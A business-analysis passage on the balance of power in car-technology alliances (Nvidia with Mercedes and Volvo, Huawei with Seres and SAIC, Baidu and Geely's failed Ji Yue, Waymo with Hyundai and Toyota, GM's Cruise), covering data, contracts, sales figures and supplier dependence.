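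A supplier with many customers can learn more than any one of them. Ali Kani of Nvidia argued for buying its technology in Axios' *Future of Mobility*: "How can anyone compete with Google and Tesla on their own?" If five carmakers each contribute 100 useful recordings of a rare situation, Mercedes gets a model trained on 500 recordings instead of 100, and its cars drive better. The other four get the same model, so Mercedes gains no lead over them. If Mercedes then leaves, it has only its own 100 recordings and must compete with four carmakers whose supplier has learned from all 500.

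The pool of recordings may become less of an advantage if driving models need less data. Wu told Hawkins that a future model might learn to drive from a rule book and 20 hours of training data. That would hardly help Mercedes in negotiations, because its own recordings would lose value too. Companies with the best models and the most computing power would gain, and Nvidia is strong in both.

Mercedes also has other suppliers. Its agreement with Nvidia excludes China, where press reports have named the Chinese driving-software company Momenta as its partner. KrASIA's *From dominance to doubt* carries a report that Källenius compared the Nvidia and Momenta systems on a long drive in the United States in mid-2023, and that Momenta's did better. That was well before Nvidia's system reached customers, so the result is weak evidence of how the two products compare today. Wu has since acknowledged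 that the early stages of the Mercedes project "were not very smooth".

Momenta gives Mercedes some leverage over Nvidia, but not in the United States, where a ban on connected-car software from companies with close ties to China rules Momenta out as a replacement. The threat to switch is more believable in Europe. Mercedes also planned two driverless versions of the S-Class, one with Nvidia and Uber and the other with Momenta for use in Abu Dhabi, according to Carsifu's *Mercedes Benz accelerates future robotaxi ecosystem* (2026). The S-Class's ability to take driving software from two companies is probably the best public evidence that Mercedes controls the design, though neither version was in full commercial service in October 2026.

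On 15 October 2026, a day before Mercedes's announcement, Volvo said it would expand a partnership with Nvidia that began in 2017. Zurvas (2026), in *Volvo NVIDIA Deal Puts Eyes-Off Driving in the Next Volvo*, reported that a future Volvo will use Hyperion, Halos and Nvidia's driving software, but that Volvo had not named the model or a launch date. The car is meant to drive from door to door, including on highways, in city traffic and when parking, and eventually to let the driver stop paying attention.

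Like Mercedes, Volvo contributes its knowledge of safety. It had already built up a driving-software company, Zenseact, so it had some experience in the field when it turned to Nvidia. Volvo already uses Google's software for the screen and will now also depend on Nvidia for the driving.

The Volvo deal puts more cars on the platform Mercedes uses, which should improve the shared model and spread its cost. But it also gives the same hardware platform and driving software to a brand that competes for many of the same buyers, so Mercedes will have to stand out through its tuning, its screens and the rest of the car. Mercedes has also become less important to Nvidia. Huang described the Mercedes project as Nvidia's first complete driving system, so in 2020 Nvidia needed a famous carmaker to prove that it could build one. By 2026 it also had Volvo, Jaguar Land Rover and Lucid, so losing Mercedes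 would matter less.

### What the open models change

Nvidia has released a family of driving models called Alpamayo that other companies can adapt. According to Wu, it published the models' design, their trained parameters and data for further training. Nvidia also sells carmakers finished driving software with a similar name, the Alpamayo Stack. Wu told 42HOW that the open model serves as a "teacher" for a smaller model, which can run on the car's computer in its place. Engineers show both models the same traffic scenes and adjust the smaller one until its answers resemble the teacher's.

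A carmaker that wants to stop using Nvidia's finished software could use the open model to train its own, or hire another company to do it. In an invented example, a replacement would cost €600 million, with €200 million for the model and €400 million for integration, testing and approval. If the open model cuts the model's cost to €50 million, the total falls to €450 million. The carmaker can then resist a price increase somewhat better, but leaving is still expensive.

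Most of the remaining cost comes from what the open model does not provide. The carmaker would need its own version of the classical stack and would have to prove to regulators that the whole system is safe. Nvidia has also started to help with that proof. Its Halos Safe programme links simulations, road tests and data from cars in use, and Mercedes and Volvo both take part, as Potter reported. A carmaker that collects years of safety evidence with these tools may have to repeat much of the work if it changes its driving software.

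Nvidia also has a commercial reason for giving the models away. Wu said that companies that use them will buy Nvidia's processors, which pays for the next models. A carmaker can replace Nvidia's driving software and remain its customer. Nissan, for example, is developing a Level 4 system with software from the British company Wayve on Nvidia's Hyperion platform, according to Nvidia. Mercedes could similarly use Momenta's software in Europe, and its next computer might still come from Nvidia.

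## Huawei, Baidu and their Chinese carmaker partners

Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, supplies driving software to carmakers, as Nvidia does. It also helps its partners design their cars and displays them in its own shops, whereas Nvidia leaves the selling to Mercedes-Benz. Huawei's car business had revenue of 26.35 billion yuan (about $3.7 billion) in 2024, nearly six times as much as in 2023, according to the Shanghai government's *Auto Shanghai unveils automakers' strategic focus on intelligence, global vision* (2025). Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, instead founded a car company with the carmaker Geely in 2021, but the company collapsed in December 2024.

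### Huawei's three forms of cooperation

According to the industry news site Gasgoo, Huawei had settled on three ways of working with carmakers by December 2021, when the Chongqing carmaker Seres launched the AITO brand with Huawei's help. In the simplest, Huawei sells parts like any other Tier 1 supplier. The carmaker chooses the parts, fits them into its own design and can buy from another supplier for the next model.

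In the second, called Huawei Inside, the carmaker buys a full software and driving system. It keeps its brand, its dealers and the design of the car, but it has to plan the electronics around Huawei's system, so replacing Huawei later would mean redoing much of that work. Avatr, an electric brand backed by the state-owned carmaker Changan, works this way. The Beijing carmaker BAIC tried it with a version of its Arcfox Alpha S, but sales were disappointing. In 2023 BAIC created a new brand, Stelato, under Huawei's closest form of cooperation, according to Gasgoo's *The "First-Generation Stalwarts" in Huawei's Ecosystem and Their New Challenges*.

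Huawei calls its closest form of partnership with carmakers the Harmony Intelligent Mobility Alliance, or HIMA. Until late 2023 it was called Smart Selection. The carmaker owns the factory and builds the car. Huawei provides driving technology and sales channels, and in exchange gets a major say in design, development, marketing and sales, according to Caixin's *Huawei Cedes Some Control Over Sales to Automaking Partners, Sources Say* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Steps Up Auto Push as It Launches New EV Brands* lists five brands: AITO with Seres, Luxeed with Chery, Stelato with BAIC, Maextro with JAC and Shangjie with SAIC.

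| | Parts | Huawei Inside | HIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Carmaker designs the car and chooses the parts | Carmaker designs the car around Huawei's system | Huawei has a major say in the whole car |
| Data | Carmaker can keep most of it | Huawei needs driving data to improve its system | Huawei also learns about shoppers in its stores |
| Customer | Carmaker and its dealers | Carmaker and its dealers | Huawei attracts many of the buyers; the carmaker's dealers deliver and service the car |

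The companies have not published their data terms, so the entries on data are inferences from who runs each system. A company that sells only the radar gets whatever recordings the carmaker chooses to share. A company that supplies the whole driving system, as Nvidia does for Mercedes, will want a contractual right to those recordings. Under HIMA, Huawei's shop staff may also know which models a buyer looked at before ordering, such as a Luxeed before an AITO.

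In July 2025, Caixin's sources said that Huawei was giving up some of its control over sales within HIMA to strengthen its ties with carmakers. However, Li (2025) reported in *Huawei's smart car alliance to build unified ecosystem* that Huawei and the five carmakers agreed in December to unify standards and work more closely on software platforms, service networks, charging and marketing. Sharing these saves money, but a carmaker that shares its software, chargers and service network with four competitors will find it harder to leave, even if it has more say over how it sells its cars.

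### SAIC and the "soul" of the car

SAIC, a state-owned carmaker from Shanghai, builds cars under its own brands and with Volkswagen and General Motors. At its annual shareholder meeting on 30 June 2021, an investor asked whether it would consider working with a company such as Huawei on autonomous driving. The chairman, Chen Hong, said this would be like having another company supply a complete solution, "so that it becomes the soul and SAIC becomes the body". He called that unacceptable and said, "we want to take the soul into our own hands" (translated in CnEVPost's *SAIC chairman rules out using Huawei's self-driving technology*, 2021).

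Chen's remark became famous as a rejection of Huawei, although it was only about adopting a complete solution and answered an investor's question about autonomous driving, according to 42HOW. By early 2025, SAIC's IM and Rising Auto brands and its venture with Audi had all used Huawei's driving or cockpit systems, according to the Shanghai government's *SAIC Motor, Huawei team up to advance smart electric vehicles* (2025).

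SAIC's annual sales fell 27%, from about 5.46 million vehicles in 2021 to 4.01 million in 2024, and BYD overtook it as China's largest carmaker. The venture with General Motors accounted for more than half of the decline, as its sales dropped from about 1.33 million to 435,000. That venture relied on petrol cars when Chinese buyers were switching to electric ones, so an earlier deal with Huawei for SAIC's own brands would hardly have prevented the fall. But SAIC now needed its own brands to sell more cars, and Huawei was good at attracting buyers. The change of policy also came with a change of chairman, as Chen retired in July 2024.

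In February 2025 SAIC and Huawei signed a comprehensive cooperation agreement, and that spring they presented a new brand, Shangjie. Its first car, the H5, went on sale in September at about 160,000 yuan, well below the cheapest AITO. The partnership covers vehicle design, the cockpit, driving technology, manufacturing, sales and service, according to SHINE's *SAIC unveils ambitious growth strategies at Auto Shanghai 2025*. For this brand, SAIC has largely accepted the kind of arrangement Chen warned about. The companies have not published what SAIC pays, who may use the data or how either could end the agreement.

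SAIC has kept most of its business outside the arrangement. The five HIMA brands together sold 580,000 cars in 2025, up 32%, according to KrASIA's *Huawei inside and everywhere at China's car show*, while SAIC alone sold about 4.5 million. SAIC has also invested in Momenta, a driving-software company that works with Mercedes, and uses an AI model from ByteDance in some Roewe and MG cars. If SAIC fell out with Huawei, it would lose one young brand and still have other suppliers for its other brands.

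SAIC's 2026 figures show little sign that Huawei has revived its sales. SAIC sold 3.147 million vehicles from January to September, making it China's largest carmaker, according to Gasgoo's *SAIC Motor overseas sales exceed 1 million units in first three quarters* (2026). It sold 1.166 million of these abroad, about 400,000 (52.4%) more than a year earlier. Its total was roughly unchanged, so its sales in China must have fallen even with the new Shangjie brand. SAIC's own brands made up 71.8% of its sales in the first half of the year, according to Gasgoo's *SAIC Motor tops first-half sales in China with VW reliance declining* (2026), but most of those cars were not Shangjies.

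### What Seres gets from Huawei, and what it pays

Seres had much less to lose than SAIC when it started working with Huawei. It began in 1986 by making springs and shock absorbers, and sold mostly cheap petrol cars and vans before moving into electric cars. Seres' *Global Offering*, the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing in late 2025, shows how AITO transformed the company.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
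|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric and plug-in cars sold | 135,054 | 150,926 | 426,885 | 172,108 |
| Revenue, billion yuan | 34.1 | 35.8 | 145.1 | 62.4 |
| Gross margin | 8.0% | 7.2% | 23.8% | 26.5% |
| Shareholders' profit or loss, billion yuan | −3.8 | −2.4 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Purchases from largest supplier, billion yuan | 5.8 | 7.2 | 42.0 | 20.0 |
| Largest supplier's share of purchases | 14.5% | 17.4% | 30.2% | 33.0% |

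Seres delivered 387,100 AITO cars in 2024, about nine in ten of its electric and plug-in cars. All the AITO cars use Huawei's cockpit and driving assistance systems. Seres acknowledges in its prospectus that any serious disruption to its relationship with Huawei could badly damage its business.

Seres's prospectus identifies its largest supplier only as "Supplier A", an IT, telecommunications and hardware company that has worked with Seres since 2019 and sells it parts, software, and sales and promotion services. This is almost certainly Huawei. If so, Seres paid Huawei the equivalent of 29% of its revenue in 2024, or about 108,000 yuan for every AITO it delivered.

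Much of this money probably went on selling the cars. Huawei's car business reported revenue of 26.35 billion yuan that year from all its customers, but Seres alone bought 42 billion yuan's worth from Supplier A. Unless the two companies count very differently, at least 15 billion yuan must have gone to other parts of Huawei, such as the division that runs its shops. Seres's accounts also suggest that much of the money went on sales. Its spending on advertising, store construction and service fees rose from 4.5 billion yuan in 2023 to 18.1 billion in 2024, more than three times what it spent on research and development.

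This also makes Seres's business look better than it is when judged by gross margin, which leaves out the cost of selling. In 2024, Seres kept 23.8 yuan of every 100 yuan of revenue after the cost of making the cars, but it spent 13.2 yuan on selling them and was left with a profit of 3.3 yuan. Even so, dependence has been profitable for Seres. Its profit attributable to shareholders was 4.7% of revenue in the first half of 2025. SAIC's was 1.7% in the first half of 2026, based on figures in *SAIC Motor posts over 70% YoY surge* (Wang, 2026).

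Buyers often first see an AITO in one of about 700 experience centres that Huawei operates, where Huawei's staff can offer a test drive and take the order. Buyers then complete the purchase and collect the car at one of more than 350 AITO User Centers, which distributors run for Seres and which also service the cars. Seres knows who its customers are because it has an AITO app and a system that records each order. But Huawei strongly influences how many customers Seres gets, because it decides how much floor space AITOs get beside Shangjie and Luxeed cars.

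Seres and Huawei signed a long-term cooperation agreement in 2024. It is not exclusive and includes no profit sharing, and neither company can end it unilaterally. The limit on termination protects Seres from a sudden break, but not necessarily from higher prices. Seres's supply contracts generally run for one year, and it negotiates prices separately. If its contracts with Huawei follow that pattern, Huawei could use Seres's dependence to demand higher prices every year without leaving the alliance.

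Huawei also needed Seres. KrASIA's figures imply that HIMA sold about 440,000 cars in 2024, so AITO made up nearly nine in ten of them. If Huawei had quarrelled with Seres then, it would have lost its best customer and the main proof that its way of making cars worked. Seres loses some of that protection as HIMA's other brands grow, just as Mercedes became less important to Nvidia after Volvo and others signed up.

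### The AITO name and a tenth of Yinwang

Until July 2024, Huawei owned the AITO name under which Seres sold cars. Seres then bought 919 trademarks, most of them connected with AITO, and 44 design patents from Huawei and related companies for about 2.5 billion yuan. If the companies parted, Seres could now keep the name and use another company's software, whereas before it could have lost both the name and Huawei's software. Drivers would notice the change, though, and some had chosen an AITO because of Huawei's involvement.

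A month later Seres agreed to pay 11.5 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) in cash for 10% of Yinwang, the company into which Huawei was moving the core of its car-technology business (Seres, 2024). Avatr had bought 10% shortly before, and Huawei kept the remaining 80%. Both deals valued the company at 115 billion yuan, according to CnEVPost's *Seres to buy 10 pct stake in Huawei's Newcool* (2024), which calls Yinwang "Newcool". Including the trademarks, Seres had committed 14 billion yuan to buying assets from Huawei, more than twice its 2024 profit.

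A 10% stake gives Seres few formal powers. Under Chinese company law, holders of a tenth of the votes can call a shareholders' meeting, but most decisions need a simple majority and the most important ones, such as a merger or a change to the articles, need two thirds. Huawei has enough votes for either, even if Seres and Avatr both object. Any stronger rights for Seres, such as a board seat or a veto on particular decisions, would have to come from the agreement among Yinwang's shareholders. Seres' *关于重大资产购买的进展公告* (2025), a progress notice to investors, records that Seres joined this agreement when it signed the purchase contract.

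The stake also gives Seres little protection against higher prices. If Yinwang charged Seres an extra 1 billion yuan a year and Yinwang's costs stayed the same, its pre-tax profit would rise by 1 billion. Seres's 10% share of that would be 100 million, leaving it 900 million worse off. The ordinary income from the stake is modest too. Yinwang's business made a profit of about 2.2 billion yuan in the first half of 2024. At that rate, Seres's share of a full year's profit would be about 450 million yuan, or 3.9% of what it paid for the stake. Seres would save nearly as much if Supplier A cut its prices by 1%.

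The stake does not seem to have given Seres much influence. Since the purchase, Huawei has launched a cheaper brand with SAIC, which competes with Seres for space in Huawei's shops and the attention of Huawei's engineers. Huawei gave up some control over sales in 2025, but it did so for its carmaking partners generally, most of which had no stake. Seres may have won concessions in private, but neither of these decisions favoured it over Huawei's other partners.

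Seres's main stated reasons for the investment were a more stable supply of components and a stronger partnership with Huawei. In its first notice about the plan, *关于筹划对外投资的提示性公告* (2024), Seres also said it would support Yinwang as an open platform for the car industry. A platform open to the whole industry can't give one carmaker much special treatment. The stake probably still helps secure supply, since Huawei would find it awkward to neglect a co-owner that is also its largest customer. Seres will also profit if Yinwang grows by selling to Seres's competitors, which may be the best financial argument for the purchase.

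Seres has also tried to strengthen its own technology. It raised HK$14.3 billion in its Hong Kong listing and planned to spend 60% of that on research and development, according to Caixin's *Seres Group Ends Flat on Hong Kong Debut After HK$14.3 Billion Listing* (2025). That share is more than its research budget for 2024, but Gasgoo points out that its main competitors spend tens of billions of yuan every year.

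### Baidu, Geely and the manufacturing licence

Baidu had worked on automated driving for years and wanted a car to demonstrate its software. In March 2021 it set up Jidu with Geely, the owner of Volvo Cars and the electric brand Zeekr. Baidu held 55% and Geely 45%, according to Caixin's *Baidu-Geely Joint EV Failure Reflects Treacherousness of Chinese Market* (2024). Baidu contributed its driving and AI technology. Geely handled hardware development, purchasing and production, and let Jidu use the technical base of its Zeekr cars.

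In China, a company needs government approval as a car manufacturer before it can sell its own models. Jidu, which Baidu controlled, did not get that approval. It launched its first model, the ROBO-01, in October 2022 at 399,800 yuan, but could not start production under its own name.

In August 2023 the partners reorganised the business around a new brand, Ji Yue. Baidu gave up its majority to get the car to market, keeping 35% while Geely held 65%, and the cars could now use Geely's manufacturing credentials. The first Ji Yue went on sale that October, a year after the launch of the ROBO-01. The delay was expensive because Tesla had cut its prices and started a price war in the meantime.

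Huawei did not need to obtain the right to make cars, because its partners already had it. It also took less financial risk than Baidu. In 2022 and 2023, Seres's shareholders lost a total of 6.3 billion yuan, while Supplier A sold Seres 13 billion yuan's worth of parts and services. Baidu, as an owner, had to share in the losses regardless of sales.

### How Ji Yue collapsed

On 11 December 2024 Ji Yue's employees received a memo about "financial strains", and the personnel department then told them that the company was closing (Yang, Zhou and Liu, *Baidu's EV dream becomes a nightmare*). The company publicly promised to keep delivering and servicing cars, but creditors and others seized more than 1,000 unsold ones. Owners protested at Baidu's and Geely's offices, wanting to know who would provide repairs and promised updates.

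The most obvious cause was weak sales. Ji Yue delivered about 14,000 cars in 2024. In October, its best month, it delivered 3,107, while Xiaomi, a phone maker that had launched its first car that spring, was selling more than 20,000 a month. Caixin puts Ji Yue's cumulative losses at 7 billion yuan, or half a million yuan for each car delivered that year. Caixin also describes chaotic management and frequent staff changes, problems that more money from either shareholder would not have fixed.

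Ji Yue, Baidu and Geely's electric-car brand, then ran out of funding. Caixin reports that the two companies had initially pledged 50 billion yuan but contributed far less, with 5 billion coming from Baidu. Baidu stopped investing after shifting its focus to large language models in late 2023, according to Caixin's *Who Abandoned Ji Yue Auto* (2024). Banks refused to renew their credit. Geely, Ji Yue's largest supplier, gave it more time to pay and became its largest creditor, but eventually halted production because payments were late, according to Caixin's *Baidu-Geely EV Brand Pledges to Maintain Deliveries as Backers' Support Wavers* (2024).

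The shareholders' interests diverged, but there is little evidence that they fought over control of the software, the data or the customer. Baidu had more promising uses for its money in AI and in its robotaxi service, Apollo Go. Geely took a hands-off approach and wanted steady income as a supplier. It was also trying to reduce overlap among its own brands, several of which sold far more cars than the venture. The simpler explanation for the halt in production is that a supplier wanted to be paid, though such a halt can also be a form of hold-up.

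Better sales might have kept both of Ji Yue's backers interested. Seres's shareholders lost nearly as much in 2022 and 2023 as Ji Yue did in its entire existence, but then the new AITO models sold well and Seres made a profit. Ji Yue's sales were rising when it closed, but were still too low to persuade anyone to fund it for another year.

Baidu and Geely agreed to help compensate the workers but did not commit any more funding to the company, according to Carscoops. Almost a year later, on 21 November 2025, a Shanghai court accepted a pre-reorganisation application from Shanghai Jidu, the company behind the brand, and appointed a law firm as provisional administrator, according to Global China EV's *Robocar is back*. In this procedure, a company negotiates with its creditors and possible investors before the court decides on a formal reorganisation.

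Jiyue's former chief executive, Xia Yiping, was reportedly looking for investors in the Middle East, while Baidu wanted to leave the business completely, according to ChinaEVHome's *JIYUE Bankruptcy Restructuring* (2025). The first creditors' meeting was due on 12 January 2026, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). No new investor or final settlement appears to have been announced since.

### ByteDance and the brand backed by Seres

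ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has a role in cars more like Huawei's than Baidu's. It supplies AI to a new brand backed by Seres and has repeatedly denied that it wants to make cars.

Saidou Technology, which Seres previously ran as its cheaper electric brand, Landian, completed a capital increase of about 6.67 billion yuan in May 2026 and presented the AIVA brand on 9 June, according to Gasgoo's *Seres launches new AIVA brand to reduce Huawei dependency* (2026). The first production model, the ME7, was due before the end of the year. More than half of the new money, 3.43 billion yuan, came from an investment vehicle set up by a company in Chongqing's Shapingba district, according to Jiemian's *字节再度否认造车：和赛豆没有股权合作* (2026). The battery maker CATL also invested, but ByteDance did not.

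Because of Saidou's name, some Chinese media described it as a car brand of Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant. On 6 June ByteDance replied that it "has no plans to build cars or launch an automotive brand" and held no equity in Saidou, according to Global Times' *ByteDance denies reports about car-making* (2026). It said it mainly provides carmakers with technology such as the Doubao model and cockpit software. In July it also denied planning to enter automated driving, according to TechNode's *ByteDance denies plans to enter smart driving business* (2026).

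These denials do not rule out a large role for ByteDance. Huawei also says that it does not build cars, yet it helps to design and sell them. ITHome's *字节跳动：没有造车或推出汽车品牌的计划，和赛豆没有股权合作* (2026) summarises a LatePost report that ByteDance's cloud company, Volcano Engine, would be more deeply involved with Seres's new brand than it had been with SAIC's Roewe, where the two companies defined and developed the product together. ByteDance has not confirmed this, and the public evidence shows only that it supplies cabin technology.

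AIVA is a way for Seres to depend less on Huawei. The brand will have its own sales channel, and one of Jiemian's sources expected its driving system to come from a supplier other than Huawei. If AIVA sells well, Seres will be in a stronger position in later negotiations over AITO, because it will have shown that it can attract buyers without Huawei's shops or software. Poor sales would show Huawei how much Seres needs its help. Either way, most of Seres's electric car business still depends on AITO.

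A carmaker can probably replace ByteDance more easily than Huawei. Gasgoo's *Why are major AI companies racing to partner with automakers?* (2026) reports that BYD, Mercedes-Benz and SAIC also use ByteDance's Doubao, and that within days in early 2025 more than 20 carmakers announced plans to use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A voice assistant needs access to functions such as the air conditioning and the seats, but if the carmaker controls that access, it can connect another model. Replacing a driving system, such as Huawei's or the one Nvidia supplies to Mercedes, takes far more integration and safety testing. ByteDance could become harder to replace if it kept the driver's account and conversation history, or if it designed the whole cockpit.

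### The American ban on Chinese car software

None of these alliances could easily sell its cars in the United States. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department adopted a rule that bans the sale of cars with connectivity software, or software for automated driving at Level 3 and above, from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. The ban starts with the 2027 model year, and a similar ban on connectivity hardware starts with the 2030 model year. Carmakers under Chinese control also can't sell new connected cars there without special permission, even if they build them in the United States with software from companies not covered by the ban.

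The rule has little effect on Seres's and SAIC's current sales. Seres earned only 2.3% of its revenue abroad in the first half of 2025, and SAIC sells more than a third of its vehicles abroad but none of its own brands in the United States. The rule is a greater burden for a carmaker such as Mercedes, which sells cars in both China and the United States. Mercedes has to maintain separate software for the American market, so it can't spread the cost of a Chinese system over all its cars.

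## Waymo, Toyota and Hyundai: carmakers as suppliers of robotaxis

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis, known as robotaxis. It buys the cars from carmakers, whereas in most other alliances the carmaker buys technology and sells the finished car under its own brand. Waymo writes the driving software, usually runs the service and deals with the passengers, while Hyundai and Toyota supply vehicles.

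Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in August 2026, most of them Jaguar I-Paces, and passengers booked them through Waymo's app or Uber, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous driving system* (2026). Passengers have little reason to care whether a Jaguar or a Hyundai turns up. They choose Waymo's brand, and Waymo answers for how the car drives, which weakens the protection that MacDuffie and colleagues thought brands and legal responsibility would give carmakers.

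### Hyundai's "tens of thousands"

Hyundai and Waymo announced a multi-year partnership in October 2024. Hyundai would build electric Ioniq 5s at its new plant in Georgia, with power doors and backup hardware, and Waymo would add its sixth-generation driving system. Waymo (2024) spoke of "significant volume over multiple years" but gave no number. Waymo was the first customer of Hyundai's new "foundry" business, which builds cars for driving-software companies.

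The first figure came from S&P Global rather than either company. Its February 2026 report, *Hyundai to supply Waymo with 50,000 Ioniq 5 autonomous vehicles by 2028*, put the deal's possible value at $2.5 billion, or $50,000 per car. Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, forecast in September that the company would build "tens of thousands" of the cars, according to Popa (2026), in *Hyundai's answer to the EV slowdown*. The companies have not published a purchase order, a minimum quantity or a penalty if Waymo buys fewer.

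Waymo's earlier announcements are a reason for caution. In 2018 it said it would take up to 20,000 I-Paces from Jaguar and up to 62,000 Pacifica minivans from Fiat Chrysler, now part of Stellantis. Eight years later its fleet is about a twentieth of that total, and it no longer uses the Pacificas. A large order is more believable now that Waymo's service is much bigger, but 50,000 cars by 2028 would still be more than twelve times its present fleet.

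Muñoz has also given different dates for the first deliveries. On 1 October he said they had begun that quarter, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). On 17 November he said Hyundai would start supplying Waymo in December and that exports would follow, according to *호세 무뇨스 현대차 CEO “웨이모에 아이오닉 5 내달 공급…해외 수출도”* (김, 2026). The earlier cars may have been for testing.

### Toyota names a factory but no volume

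Toyota signed a preliminary agreement with Waymo in April 2025 and announced the next phase on 30 October 2026. It will build a robotaxi version of its electric bZ4X at its Takaoka plant in Japan. The companies will begin testing a fleet in Japan in 2027, and plan to take the car to the United Kingdom and other Waymo markets in later years. Toyota (2026) does not give the number of cars, their price or a date for the first paying passengers. For 2027, Toyota has promised only "initial operations to test and validate" the cars, although Herger (2026), in *Waymo and Toyota Announce Robotaxi Partnership*, describes a robotaxi fleet on Tokyo's streets by then.

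Toyota will do more of the assembly than Hyundai. Its workers will build the car and install Waymo's hardware in the same plant, whereas the Georgia-built Hyundais go to a plant in Arizona for that step. Toyota will therefore learn how to fit the sensors and computers at scale, which could help if it later wants them in cars it sells to the public. But the driving software belongs to Waymo, and Toyota gives up the control of software and the contact with customers that it kept when it rented computers from AWS.

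| | Hyundai Ioniq 5 | Toyota bZ4X |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Multi-year partnership, October 2024 | Preliminary agreement, April 2025; next phase, October 2026 |
| Volume | "Tens of thousands", according to Hyundai's chief executive | None published |
| Firm order | None published | None published |
| Waymo's hardware | Installed in Arizona | Installed at Toyota's plant |
| Timing | Deliveries from late 2026 | Testing in Japan in 2027 |
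| Privately owned cars | No published plan | The companies will "continue to explore" the idea |

The last row could matter most to Toyota, which sells around ten million cars a year. Offering Waymo's driving system in even a small share of them could create a business far larger than the robotaxi fleet. Toyota would then be buying driving technology again, as Mercedes-Benz does from Nvidia, and would have to negotiate over fees, data and the driver's account. Eighteen months after the preliminary agreement, the companies have announced no model or date.

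### What each side brings

The carmaker's most obvious asset is its factories. Chiang (2026) reported in *Hyundai says one year of output beats Tesla's 10-year sales* that Hyundai's software chief, Park Min-woo, described manufacturing as a core advantage in the competition over AI for machines. Waymo has never mass-produced a car, and a plant like Hyundai's costs billions of dollars.

A robotaxi also needs brakes and steering that keep working after a fault. If the power assistance fails in an ordinary car, the driver can press the pedal harder or pull harder on the wheel. A robotaxi may have nobody in the front seat, so it needs a second controller and a second power supply that can bring it to a safe stop. Waymo can't easily add these to a finished car, because they involve the carmaker's own wiring, control units and safety tests.

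The carmaker is also responsible for getting the vehicle itself approved. In the United States, it certifies that the car meets federal safety standards. A modified production model with a steering wheel and pedals is much easier to certify than a new kind of vehicle without them. In Europe, the only approval that covers the whole EU allows 1,500 fully automated cars a year for each vehicle type, Popa notes. Under that rule, a second model would double the number of cars Waymo could add. National approvals can allow more, and Waymo plans to start in Munich under German law in late 2027.

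Waymo brings the driving software and the experience of running it. It operates in 15 American cities and has completed tens of millions of driverless trips, according to *Waymo taps AMD chips for autonomous driving compute* (Mitchell, 2026). Each trip can produce recordings of rare situations, which Waymo can use to improve the software in every car model it runs. Waymo also holds the operating permits. In California, for example, a company needs one permit to run cars without a driver and another to charge passengers for the ride. Waymo would keep its permits and passengers if Hyundai left.

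Waymo has been clearest about its data terms with Zeekr, the Geely brand that builds its Ojai van in China. After a Republican senator accused Waymo of "getting in bed with China", a spokesperson said it would share no driving technology, sensor data or rider information with Zeekr, which provides only the base vehicle, according to Parameter. Hyundai and Toyota may have better terms, since working with them does not raise the same political objection. In its announcement, Toyota said only that the companies would explore how "insights" from Waymo's operations could improve safety for other road users.

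### Waymo's other suppliers

Waymo has four models in use or in preparation, from Jaguar, Zeekr, Hyundai and Toyota. Zeekr's Ojai costs about $75,000 less to produce than the Jaguar it replaces, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*, and Morgan Stanley puts the finished vehicle at about $125,000. But Zeekr ships it to Arizona as a stripped shell to limit the tariff, and a stricter American rule on Chinese vehicles could cut off the supply. Hyundai's plant in Georgia protects Waymo against that risk, while Zeekr gives Waymo an alternative if Hyundai asks for too much, at least as long as the imports continue.

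Having several suppliers also helps when a carmaker drops a model. Jaguar no longer makes the I-Pace, which would have been a much bigger problem for Waymo if it had no other car to expand with. Waymo still needs spare parts for its Jaguars.

Waymo has applied the same approach to its computers. In August 2026 it published details of two chips it had designed, which together perform more than 1,000 trillion calculations per second. They clean up data from the cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and pass it to other processors. The Next Web's *Waymo built its own robotaxi chip and published its supplier list* explains that these chips do not decide what the car does, so Waymo still needs other companies' chips. Waymo (2026) named seven hardware partners, including Nvidia, AMD, Samsung and the chip manufacturer TSMC.

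In December 2026 Waymo and AMD announced a multi-year agreement under which AMD's processors will support the car's perception, planning and control. Mitchell reports that the companies did not disclose the price, the number of vehicles or whether the deal is exclusive. AMD was already on the August list, so the agreement extends an existing relationship.

The chips make Waymo less dependent on Nvidia, which supplies it with hardware but also sells a driving system to Waymo's potential competitors. Moving software between chips takes work, so Waymo's threat to leave Nvidia is probably stronger for new generations of the computer than for cars already on the road. Because Waymo brings its own computer, it also doesn't have to accept whichever processor Hyundai or Toyota has chosen for the rest of the car, and it can use much the same design in all its car models.

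### The carmakers' case

Hyundai needs orders for its Georgia plant, which it planned when American demand for electric cars looked stronger and has since adapted to build more hybrids. Fleet orders are more predictable than sales to the public, as 金融界's *现代汽车为Waymo造车* (2026) points out, though only if Waymo expands as planned. Building 50,000 cars for Waymo between late 2026 and the end of 2028 would use roughly 8% of the plant's original planned capacity of 300,000 vehicles a year, which would help, but Hyundai would still need ordinary buyers.

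Muñoz said in September that the robotaxi business was already profitable. That is surprising because its main customer had yet to receive its first cars for commercial service. Payments for engineering work or sales to Hyundai's own robotaxi company could explain the profit, but Hyundai has not published separate accounts for the business.

The carmaker still risks selling fewer cars than it planned for. To use invented figures, if Hyundai spends $200 million on the backup systems, doors and testing, that comes to $4,000 per car at 50,000 cars but $20,000 at 10,000. Without a guaranteed minimum order, Hyundai could lose money on cars that looked profitable when it agreed the price. It has reduced this risk by also using robotaxi versions of the Ioniq 5 in its own venture, and Muñoz says other driving companies are interested.

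### What Cruise cost General Motors

A carmaker can instead pay for the driving system and the taxi service itself. GM bought the start-up Cruise in 2016 and spent more than $10 billion on it. It once expected Cruise to bring in $50 billion a year by 2030.

In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding information about the accident. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide.

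GM stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. It said expanding the service would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market. It moved the technical work into driver assistance for its own cars and expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

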